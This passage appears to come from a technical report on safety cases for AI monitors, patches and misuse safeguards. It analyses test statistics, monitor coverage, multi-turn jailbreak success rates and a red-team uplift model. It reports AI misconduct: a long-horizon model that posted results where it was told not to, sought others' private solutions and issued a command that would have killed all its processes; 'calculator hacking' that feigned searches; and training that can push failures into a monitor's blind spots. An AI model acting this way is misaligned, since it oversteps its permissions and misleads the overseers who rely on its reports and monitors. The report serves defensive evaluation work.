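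The bound is of no use for a learned monitor, because pB is the probability that the monitor can ever miss a failure, and a single miss in testing raises pB to 1. The bound then equals pA, the failure rate of the model without a monitor, so the developer gets no credit for having one. Littlewood and Rushby say that if a possibly perfect channel fails a test, its developers must replace it entirely.

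Learned models nearly always have such failures. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) write that the failures are "too easy to find" and doubt that a possibly perfect learned model exists for any real application (*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*). Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues say the simple product applies only in special cases where one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect (*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*).

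Writing a monitor by hand does not guarantee perfection either. The laser monitor failed to prevent at least 24% of crashes in every test. Littlewood and Rushby point out that even a perfect monitor guarantees only the property it checks. Software might detect every object within braking distance, and the car might still be unable to stop in time for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. The argument for perfection is more plausible for simple machinery around a learned monitor, such as a switch that stops the model when its permission expires.

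### Including the harm from false alarms

A count of missed failures is only part of the residual risk. Littlewood and Rushby also include false alarms. In simplified form, their calculation is:

risk = missed failures × harm per failure + false alarms × harm per false alarm

In the earlier example, about 999,000 of the million cases were harmless. If the monitor intervenes in 0.1% of them, it causes 999 false alarms. If each false alarm does one hundredth as much harm as a failure, as an unnecessary refusal might, together they add the equivalent of about 10 failures to the 89 that remain. The monitor is then clearly worth having, because the model alone would have caused 1,000 failures. But if a false alarm does as much harm as a failure, as unnecessary hard braking might, the total is equivalent to 1,088 failures, and the monitor does more harm than it prevents.

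Improving the model leaves fewer failures for the monitor to stop, but the monitor still causes about as many false alarms. After retraining, the monitor stops 119 of the remaining 240 failures and causes about 999 false alarms. It may therefore no longer be worth using, even if it was when the developer first wrote the safety case.

An average false alarm rate can also hide the false alarms that do the most damage. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, which went into a series of stalls in 1997. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The plane was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instruments went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as designed, but its designers had chosen a sign of faulty data that could also appear in a real emergency.

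### What a test with no failures proves

A developer needs test results to put numbers into these formulas. If a system fails each random test with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. So if the system passes all n tests, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 tests and 0.1% for 3,000. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

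Only cases in which the model fails count towards the sample size, n, for measuring coverage. A monitor that catches all 300 failures in a random sample probably has coverage of at least 99%. Running it on a million harmless cases would help to measure its false alarm rate but not its coverage.

Measuring the model's failure rate and the monitor's coverage separately can reduce testing, an attraction that Terrosi and colleagues mention, but only if the developer can produce failures outside ordinary use, such as in simulation. Suppose the model fails once in 1,000 cases and the safety case has to show that no more than one failure in a million cases gets through. The monitor then needs coverage of 99.9%, and showing this takes 3,000 failures without a miss. Collecting those failures from ordinary use would take about 3 million cases, as many as testing the whole system directly. If the developer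 produces them another way, the developer has to show that they resemble the failures that occur in use.

The 3/n rule also requires the tests to be a random sample of real use. Littlewood and Rushby say test cases must occur with exactly the same probabilities as in operation, and testers must have a reliable way to judge whether each response was correct. They think such testing can support claims of failure rates as low as about 1 in 10,000. Red-team attacks do not meet the sampling requirement because attackers look for the cases most likely to fail.

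Failures also tend to cluster, which reduces the information in a test. In Seaquest, Cao and colleagues found that the checks missed 52% of 168 failures. If those failures were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. But many failures came from the same few changes or the same programs, and when the researchers allowed for this, the 95% interval ran from 32% to 71%. Similarly, a developer learns much less from a thousand rewordings of one jailbreak than from a thousand unrelated jailbreaks.

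Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a record without failures is weak evidence, since after n hours without a failure, the odds of another n hours without one are only about even. They add that developers need less testing if they already have good reasons for confidence. A learned monitor offers fewer such reasons than a simple hand-written one, so its safety case depends more on testing.

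### How a detection rate enters the argument

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to combine these figures in a safety case. Its illustrative example is a network that recognises stop signs on German roads. The target is 99.99% confidence that the network misses a sign without giving any warning in at most 0.2% of cases. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, the network must miss fewer than 149. A rate of exactly 0.2% would produce about 200 misses, but the limit is stricter because a network with a higher rate could get fewer misses in one test by luck.

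Some images will come from outside the intended conditions, perhaps because the car has crossed into France or because Germany has changed its signs. Kläs and colleagues assume that this happens in 0.05% of cases and that the network always fails when it does. This uses up a quarter of the target before the network has made any mistakes on German roads. The permitted failure rate there becomes:

(0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

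A monitor relaxes this requirement, because a failure that it detects no longer counts as a miss without warning. In the example, the network fails on about 200 of the test images and the monitor catches 85 of those failures, or 42.5%. With so few failures to go on, the safety case can claim coverage of only 30% at the required confidence. The permitted failure rate rises to:

(0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005 − 0.30) ≈ 0.0021

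The network could therefore fail about 40% more often and the system would still meet the same target. Kläs and colleagues then add a location check and an allowance for wrong labels in the test data. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Permitted failure rate on German roads |
| --- | --- |
| Test results alone | 0.0020 |
| 0.05% of use is outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 |
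| The monitor catches at least 30% of failures | 0.0021 |
| A location check detects about half of the use outside the intended conditions | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% of the test images have the wrong label | 0.0015 |

One wrong label in a thousand cancels the gains from both the monitor and the location check, because Kläs and colleagues assume that each wrong label could hide a failure. Labels for disguised requests to a chat assistant are probably less reliable than labels for stop signs, so the allowance for wrong labels could easily be larger for a language model.

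Kläs and colleagues give no numerical credit to most detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of such inputs from which to measure coverage. A check on the car's location is an exception, because developers can estimate how often cars leave the country. Kläs and colleagues still recommend the other detectors as a last line of defence.

Combining two uncertain claims can lower confidence in the result. Littlewood and Rushby cite the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If a developer is 95% confident in the limit on the model's failure rate and 95% confident in the monitor's coverage, the combined confidence in the residual rate may be only 90%. In the stop-sign example, 99.99% confidence in each claim gives 99.98% combined, so the loss hardly matters.

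A better model also makes it harder to prove that the monitor works. Suppose engineers retrain the stop-sign network and it now fails on 50 of the 100,000 images. If the monitor catches 21 of those, almost the same share as before, the coverage the engineers can claim at 99.99% confidence drops from 30% to about 18%. To claim 30% again, they would have to find more failures, and each failure now takes four times as many images to find.

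## Testing whether the fix works in other conditions

To estimate the residual risk, a developer needs the failure rate in real use, which most tests do not measure. Some measure the failure rate under conditions the tester chose, and others produce only a list of failures.

| Test | What it yields | What it can support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample of expected use | A failure rate for that use | An estimate of the residual risk |
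| Held-out variants of the failure | A failure rate for those variants | A claim that the fix works beyond its training examples |
| Shifted conditions, such as another language | A separate failure rate for each condition | A decision on which conditions the safety case can cover |
| Deliberate search | A list of failures | A claim that the remaining failures are hard to find, if the search was strong |
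| Replay of past incidents | A list of incidents caught and missed | A claim that the fix handles those incidents |
| Silent trial, in which a monitor reads live traffic but does not intervene | A false alarm rate and a rough figure for coverage | A choice of threshold before the monitor goes live |

### Random samples of expected use

Recent use is the best available stand-in for future use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI samples it. The team picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeps each conversation up to and including that message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is a forecast, which the team can compare with the real rate after release.

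Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance.

This matters for patches because developers naturally test a patch on prompts that used to fail, which makes any patch look more effective than it is. Suppose a model fails at random on 10% of attempts at a certain kind of prompt. If the developer collects the prompts on which it failed and runs the same model on them again, it will fail on only about 10% of them, which looks like a 90% improvement even without a patch. To measure the patch's effect, the developer also has to rerun the original model on the same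 prompts.

The forecasts were less good at predicting exact rates. Most fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and overall they were no more accurate than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect simulation.

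A random sample is also likely to miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI's sample left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so its rates do not cover them.

Simulation is harder when the model uses tools, because an untested model could do real damage on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code the user had been working on, examples of past responses, and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulation was run without these resources. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often in the simulation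 as in the original sessions, which is more reassuring, because a realistic session might still fail to provoke the same misbehaviour.

An outside reviewer rarely has access to private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used the public WildChat dataset instead, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. A reviewer could still use forecasts that accurate to check whether a developer's claimed rate is far off.

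### Held-out variants and shifted conditions

Developers test whether a patch works beyond its training examples by holding back some variants of the failure. If they split a collection of jailbreaks at random, near-copies of the same trick will end up in both the training and test sets. Holding back a whole family, such as every role-play jailbreak, is a harder and more informative test.

The failure rate from such a test depends on the mix of variants. Suppose a patched assistant gives in to 2% of role plays and 20% of disguised mathematics problems. In a test with equal numbers of each, the failure rate would be 11%. If nine in ten real attempts are role plays, the rate in use would be 3.8%, but it would rise towards 20% as attackers noticed which trick worked better. Developers should therefore report the failure rate for each variant separately.

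Dividing the results leaves fewer cases in each group. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tested an external safeguard for language models on 25 harmful tool tasks per model, so one task changes the rate by four percentage points. In a later round with six models, two of 18 comparisons were statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would be significant by chance even if the safeguard did nothing.

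In a shifted test, developers change the conditions around the failure, such as the language, subject, conversation length or available tools. For example, the threshold for the activation cap described earlier suited English but probably no other language, and developers could not have discovered this by testing only in English.

The length of the conversation can matter a great deal. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, attacked 15 commercial models with single prompts and with longer conversations. They work for Cisco, which sells security products and so has an interest in the result. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives some of the success rates:

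| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Three Amazon models resisted conversations better than single prompts, and the other 12 models resisted them less well. The study averaged about 97 conversations per model, so the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude in the last column could be due to chance, but the increases from one column to the next are too large to be due to chance. Switching on step-by-step reasoning reduced the success rate of conversations against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%, so a test result applies only to the configuration that the developer tested.

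Attackers do better in conversations partly because they can respond to a refusal, but a conversation's length may also weaken a model's safeguards by itself. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tracked how often models replied safely at each turn while another language model played the attacker. The models became less safe as the conversations went on, and the paper suggests that more effective attacker prompts were not the cause.

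*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found a much smaller effect for longer tasks that use tools. Across eight models, the refusal rate differed from the single-exchange rate by 6.3 percentage points on average. Four models refused more often in the longer tasks and four less often. The two tests differed in their prompts and tools, so the comparison is rough. Still, a long task and a persistent attacker are evidently different conditions, and a developer should test both.

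Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. With five languages, four subjects, three conversation lengths, and tools on or off, there are 120 combinations. Twenty well-chosen combinations can include every pair of conditions, such as Swahili with long conversations. Testing those twenty would reveal a patch that fails whenever two particular conditions occur together, but might miss one that fails only when three do.

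### Anthropic on single-prompt tests

In a paper dated 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that developers should judge whole conversations. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they show that the user is targeting vulnerable people.

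Anthropic recommends having an AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. This rule is sensible, but the resulting failure rate is per conversation rather than per reply. If a model gives an inappropriate reply 1% of the time, independently at each turn, it will fail almost 10% of ten-turn conversations. A safety case has to state which rate it reports, or a reader could mistake one for the other.

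The paper also distinguishes observing how a model behaves from testing whether a particular change altered its behaviour. Supporting a claim about a patch requires the second, which means running the same conversations on the model before and after the patch.

Much of Anthropic's other advice concerns scoring. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that results can change with details such as the order of answers in a multiple-choice test. Kumari adds that an AI judge may pass a reply because it contains a warning, even if it also contains harmful information. Anthropic therefore wants developers to check AI judges against human experts.

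Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts, which partly undercuts the case for testing whole conversations. However, their samples already began with real conversations, and they were forecasting misbehaviour in ordinary use. A developer who wants to know how well a patch withstands a determined user still needs to test it over several turns, with a real or simulated user responding to the model.

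### Deliberate search and silent trials

A deliberate search finds failures that a random sample would almost never contain, but how many it finds depends on who is searching. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated attacker with participants in its bug bounties. Both had attacked three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, using the same eight questions. The automated attacker beat the best human result in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Although Anthropic made the comparison itself, the results suggest that the bounties alone made the classifiers look more robust than they were.

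Comparing two searches of the same model can also give some idea of what both missed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of a Claude model in *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026). METR noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught, and took this as a sign that there might be more that went undetected.

A developer can roughly estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered by having two teams search separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so its 15 are perhaps half of all the kinds that exist. That would make 30 in total, of which the teams know 25. The true total is probably higher, because some failures are hard for both teams to find. The estimate also doesn't measure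 how often each kind of failure occurs.

In a silent trial, the developer runs a monitor on live traffic and records its alarms without intervening. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a similar setup, in which a monitor at OpenAI reviewed tens of millions of sessions by internal coding agents and flagged problems within 30 minutes, without blocking anything. It caught every incident that employees had reported and others they had not. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so we cannot use their reports to estimate how many subtle failures the monitor missed.

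Estimating coverage requires people to check sessions that the monitor did not flag. Suppose a monitor reads a million sessions, flags 1,000 and is right about 90 of them. Reviewers then read 10,000 of the unflagged sessions. If they find no failures, the estimated coverage is 100%. If they find one, it represents about 100 missed failures, and the estimate drops to 47%. A second failure would lower it to 31%. The false alarm rate is far easier to estimate because reviewers only need to check the 1,000 flagged sessions.

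A silent trial does not test the fallback, and it gives attackers no refusals to learn from. Before the trial starts, the developer has to decide what staff should do if the monitor flags something dangerous.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Even with a representative sample, a developer can misjudge a fix by measuring the wrong thing. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that compare the whole system with and without a monitor. The measures use a safety score for how safe the outcomes are and a mission score for how much of its job the system completes.

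- Safety gain is the average increase in the safety score when the monitor is on.
- Residual hazard is the average difference between the safety score of a perfect model and that of the monitored system.
- Availability cost is the average drop in the mission score when the monitor is on.

Suppose engineers simulate 100 drives. Without a monitor, the car crashes in 10 and completes the other 90. The monitor stops the car safely in seven of those 10 drives. It also stops the car in 15 drives that would have gone well, and in one of those another vehicle hits it from behind. The safety score is 1 for a drive without a crash, and the mission score is 1 for a completed drive.

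| | Without monitor | With monitor | Perfect model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drives without a crash | 90 | 96 | 100 |
| Drives completed | 90 | 75 | 100 |

The three measures are:

safety gain = (96 − 90) / 100 = 0.06

residual hazard = (100 − 96) / 100 = 0.04

availability cost = (90 − 75) / 100 = 0.15

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the system without the monitor, which is 0.10 here. The monitor prevented 7 of the 10 crashes, so its coverage is 70%, but it also caused one new crash, so it removed only 60% of the hazard.

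Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a simulated car that had to stop when a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. They ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare. When they counted errors by the pedestrian detector, safety gain was 0.187, residual hazard 0.060 and availability cost 0.065, so the monitor seemed to remove about three-quarters of the hazard with little loss of availability.

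They then scored the same monitor on accidents. Safety gain and residual hazard were both 0.075, so it prevented only half of the accidents, and availability cost rose to 0.800. A single false alarm raised availability cost so much because the car stopped for the rest of the simulation. A real car could drive on, so 0.800 is probably too high, but the problem had not shown up at all in the error count.

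In another of their tests, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. It removed about 80% of the hazard when the researchers counted the unsafe sites it rejected, but only about a third when they scored where the drone actually landed. If the monitor rejects a safe site, the drone may have nowhere else to land and have to come down by parachute wherever it is.

Some errors do no harm. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance. The paper's monitors predict the dangerous outcome rather than the error. For an aircraft that must stay within five metres of a runway's centre line, the monitor forecasts how far the aircraft will stray and acts on the pessimistic end of the forecast. A test of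 such a monitor has to check that each warning comes early enough for the system or a person to respond.

Measuring a chat assistant's safety by counting refusals is a similar mistake to counting detector errors. Anthropic points out in its November paper that a model could refuse every question about suicide and score well while leaving people in a crisis without help. A better safety score would reflect what happened to the user, and the mission score would count the legitimate questions the assistant answered.

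Like coverage, all three measures hold only for the model and conditions in the test, as Guerin and colleagues warn.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of a model flaw it had discovered in use and a fix it had then tested by replay. The model could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to staff for limited, monitored use, during which it took several unwanted actions. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on and submitted them to GitHub, a site for sharing code. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on.

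OpenAI's existing tests had not caught these failures, so it paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to remember them better. The new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually may not look acceptable together.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

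The replay shows that the new safeguards work better on these incidents, but it does not provide a failure rate, because OpenAI does not say how many situations it replayed or how many actions the safeguards missed. OpenAI also already knew what had gone wrong in these situations, and it had used such incidents to write its new tests. The replay would have been stronger evidence if OpenAI had withheld some of the incidents from everyone who worked on the fix.

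OpenAI also notes that the model might not repeat the same unwanted action, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed environment was imperfect, so the results are easy to misread. Suppose the model misbehaves again in 12 of 20 situations and the monitor catches 10 of them. No harm gets through in 18 of the 20 situations, but the monitor's coverage is 10 out of 12, because the other eight did not test it. Those eight also don't show that the training worked, since the original model might have behaved well the second time too. Running each situation many times, with and without the training, would separate the effect of the training from the effect of rerunning the situation.

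The judgement that the missed actions were minor also needs checking. In one of them, the model gave a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop in its computing environment, but the command timed out before it ran. If OpenAI rated this action as minor because nothing happened, a similar command might do serious harm if it ran.

The lack of reported problems in the weeks after access resumed is also weak evidence, because the monitor was one of the main ways to notice them. OpenAI had given users better tools for inspecting sessions, which provide a partly independent check.

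thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, gives OpenAI credit for pausing the model but warns that patching one problem after another amounts to "sitting on a time bomb". The danger is that each patch removes the failures that staff can see and leaves the rest. In OpenAI's favour, it says that better results on the tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in real use, which suggests that the fixes reached beyond the incidents themselves. It published no figures for this.

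A model may not repeat its actions in a new test, but a developer can still test the monitor by feeding it a recording of the original incident. According to Business Today, OpenAI did this in its October 2026 replay of the Hugging Face incident, and the monitors raised an early alert. Staff might not have acted on such an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

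### When the monitor has trained the patch

Developers who have a monitor may use it to train the patch, by rewarding the model for answers that the monitor passes. This takes little extra effort and may work well. But the model can earn the reward either by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the monitor does not detect, and developers cannot use the monitor to find out which happened.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 harmful answers on a large set of prompts, and the monitor flags 90 of them. After training, the monitor flags nine. If the patch reduced every kind of harmful answer by the same proportion, the monitor missed one, and 10 remain in total. But if training pushed the model towards wording that the monitor misses, it might have missed 50, leaving 59 in total. In both cases, the number of flagged answers falls by 90%.

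Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, holds that a developer can rely on a pre-release test only if it has some reason to believe that training has not made bad behaviour harder to detect without removing it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist makes a related criticism of Anthropic's testing of Claude 4. Anthropic ran the same tests on many versions of the model during training and used the results to guide further training. If it kept going until a version passed, as nostalgebraist suspects, the released model was bound to pass. These are arguments rather than experiments, and they don't show how often training hides a failure instead of removing it.

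Using a monitor only to choose between finished patches weakens the evidence it provides in the same way, though probably less. A developer who tries 50 patches and keeps the one the monitor flags least often has partly selected for failures that it misses.

As a precaution, developers can keep one monitor out of training and selection, as they do with test data. This monitor should be trained on different examples with different labels, or it may miss the same failures as the first. People should also read a random sample of the patched model's answers, including those that no monitor flagged, and use it to estimate the first monitor's coverage again. In the example, coverage would still be 90% if the patch had reduced all kinds of failure by the same proportion, but would have fallen to about 15% if the failures had shifted to kinds the monitor misses. In the second case, the developer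 would also need to run a different monitor alongside the patched model.

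## Safeguards against misuse: from red-team hours to risk

Some language models are capable of helping a person make a weapon or break into a computer network, and a determined user can sometimes get around their safeguards. A red team can measure how long this takes, but a developer who learns that a jailbreak takes 40 hours still doesn't know whether the model is safe enough to release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes one way to estimate risk from such a measurement. The developer in the paper is hypothetical, so the safety case illustrates a method and isn't evidence about any real model.

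### The claim and the people it covers

The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from a class of risks above a threshold T. The harm could be measured in deaths per year or financial damage. If the developer's policy describes risk in words such as "high", someone first has to decide what number the word stands for.

Three further claims support the top one. The first is that the assistant can raise the risk above T only by helping novices along one route to harm. The second is that the risk from that route stays below T as long as the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows certain procedures. The third is that the developer will keep them in place.

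A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. These definitions exclude states and expert groups, so the safety case does not cover them.

The developer uses both patches and monitors. It trains the assistant to refuse and runs classifiers on prompts and answers. It also checks users' identities, bans those who keep making suspicious requests, and pays for reported jailbreaks. It retrains the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

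### Measuring the effort per request

Experts on the route to harm write a set of requests that a real attacker would need answered. Red teamers then try to get the answers in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's answer). The scores give a curve for each red teamer, showing how many requests the model had fulfilled for them after a given number of hours.

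Bans would disrupt this exercise, because a banned red teamer stops looking for jailbreaks. The developer therefore lets red teamers continue and tells them when they would have lost their account. Each time, it adds to their score the time it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which a separate team measures. If that takes four days, a red teamer who works for ten days and would have lost three accounts gets a score of 22 days.

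The test also needs to adjust for daily retraining. A red teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could work through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before the next retraining. In the example, a real novice would benefit from at most three answers a day, because the rest of the work takes place away from the computer. The developer therefore also retrains after every three requests fulfilled in the test.

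### From effort to risk

The uplift model turns these curves into an estimate of added risk. It calculates the expected harm per year with the assistant and subtracts the expected harm without it:

added risk = R(safeguarded assistant) − R(no assistant)

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long actors are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The integral is the average chance of success across actors. Only p(t) differs between the two terms.

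The printed formula for the risk without an assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This must be a slip, because by the definitions it should contain the curve without any assistant.

Experts estimate the success curves for no assistant and for an unprotected one. The red-team results then give the curve for the safeguarded assistant:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

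An actor using the unprotected assistant makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. Getting the same r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days. The equation assumes that this delay doesn't change the actor's eventual chance of success.

Suppose an actor makes two requests a day, and the safeguards add three-quarters of a day to each request. In 30 days, the actor gets 24 answers instead of 60. Without safeguards, 24 answers would take 12 days, so the chance of success after 30 days with safeguards equals the chance after 12 days without them. Similarly, 120 days with safeguards are equivalent to 48 days without them.

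The table gives invented chances of success for a population in which 80% of actors give up after 30 days and 20% after 120.

| | After 30 days | After 120 days | Average per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.28% |
| Unprotected assistant | 1% | 8% | 2.40% |
| Safeguarded assistant | 0.2% | 3% | 0.76% |

The unprotected assistant raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0.28% to 2.40%, an increase of 2.12 percentage points. The safeguarded one raises it by 0.48 points, which is 77% less. With five attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, the added risk falls from 106 expected deaths a year to 24. Whether 24 is acceptable depends on T.

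More than 80% of the remaining added risk comes from the 20% of actors who are persistent. If persistent actors made up 30% of the population instead, the added risk per attempt would rise by about 40%, to 0.0067. The estimate is therefore sensitive to what share of actors would keep trying for months, which is very hard to find out.

### Why the shape of the curve matters

A safeguard that slows an attacker on every request works far better than one the attacker has to beat only once. Suppose an actor needs five days to find a universal jailbreak and nothing slows them down afterwards. The 30-day actors then have 25 days of unprotected help, and the 120-day actors have 115. Linear interpolation between the success rates already given puts the added risk per attempt at about 0.019, only about 12% lower than it would be without the safeguards. Daily retraining matters so much in the example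 because, if it makes each jailbreak stop working quickly, the attacker has to keep spending time on finding new ones.

Averaging over red teamers can also be misleading. Suppose half of them get every answer at once and the other half need an extra day and a half per request. The average delay is still three-quarters of a day, but half the actors get the full benefit of the unprotected assistant, while the others do about as well as they would without AI. The added risk is 0.0106 per attempt, more than twice the figure for a uniform delay. Clymer and colleagues keep the whole spread of results for this reason, although their equation is easier to read if E(r) is treated as a single number.

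The equation also needs a lower limit. If the safeguards slowed users down enough, the equation would assign them a smaller chance of success than people without the assistant, and the assistant would seem to reduce risk. In practice, a frustrated user would stop using the assistant and continue without it.

### Are the assumptions safe?

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose assumptions that err toward overstating the risk. For example, the developer can let red teamers start with the easiest requests, which overstates the risk because a real attacker needs answers in a particular order.

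The set of requests has to represent what attackers would ask, which is difficult when there are many routes to harm. The developer can instead test requests that are especially easy or close to harmless uses, and argue that anyone who fails on these would fail on the rest. When the real requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, the developer has to use milder substitutes and show that the safeguards treat both kinds alike. The people who build the safeguards should never see the test set.

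The red team should be at least as capable as the novices. In the example, the developer hires people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. The red-teamers hold no shares in the company, because a shareholder might want the release to go ahead. They can buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. Shah and colleagues would also give a red team advantages that attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a less sensitive monitor, because attackers may put in far more effort.

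The safety case compares the average red teamer with the average novice. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, a novice needs only the skill to copy it, so the best attacker in the world may matter more than the average one. The developer responds to this problem by keeping the red team working after release, with access to whatever appears online.

The model also assumes the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, which underestimates the added risk if the assistant encourages people to try. In the example, if its release raised the number of attempts from five a year to ten, the added risk would be about 62 expected deaths a year instead of 24.

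The safety case also assumes that the assistant will behave in use as it does in tests, partly because language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. That assumption is now harder to defend, because developers have since reported models that often recognise tests, as the anti-scheming study found. This matters less for the classifiers than for refusal training, which is also one of the safeguards under test.

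Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and say developers should treat its results with caution if a decision depends on its details. They still think an uncertain model is generally better than none. They also warn that combining many cautious assumptions could cause false warnings and burden developers for no benefit.

Their doubts are justified, because the safety case's only evidence that the uplift model is conservative is "expert assessment", and it doesn't explain how the experts would reach it. Feakins and colleagues, who criticise this and other safety cases, object to the same kind of gap elsewhere. The model is probably more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating deaths, because a tenfold error in the number of attempts or the damage per success changes the estimated added risk tenfold but doesn't affect the 77%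 reduction.

### Acting within a month

A red-team result from before release can go out of date in a day if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. The developer in the example therefore promises to keep testing and to act within one month of finding that the risk is on course to exceed T. The developer can strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak appears that completely disables the safeguards. From then on, each novice continues from the point already reached, progressing as fast as with the unprotected assistant. With the parameters the researchers chose, the yearly risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because attempts take so long.

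The paper calls the month "arbitrary", and it stands for however long a developer would need to respond. The month begins when the developer notices the problem, but the three months begin when the jailbreak appears, so the developer has about two months to notice. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not attract more attempts, which seems optimistic for one that has become public. Restricting access does not take back the answers that people already have.

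The rule fails for harm that needs only a few answers or a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such harms as an open question. They probably include some cyberattacks, since an attacker can use a working exploit the same day.

### One model, two releases

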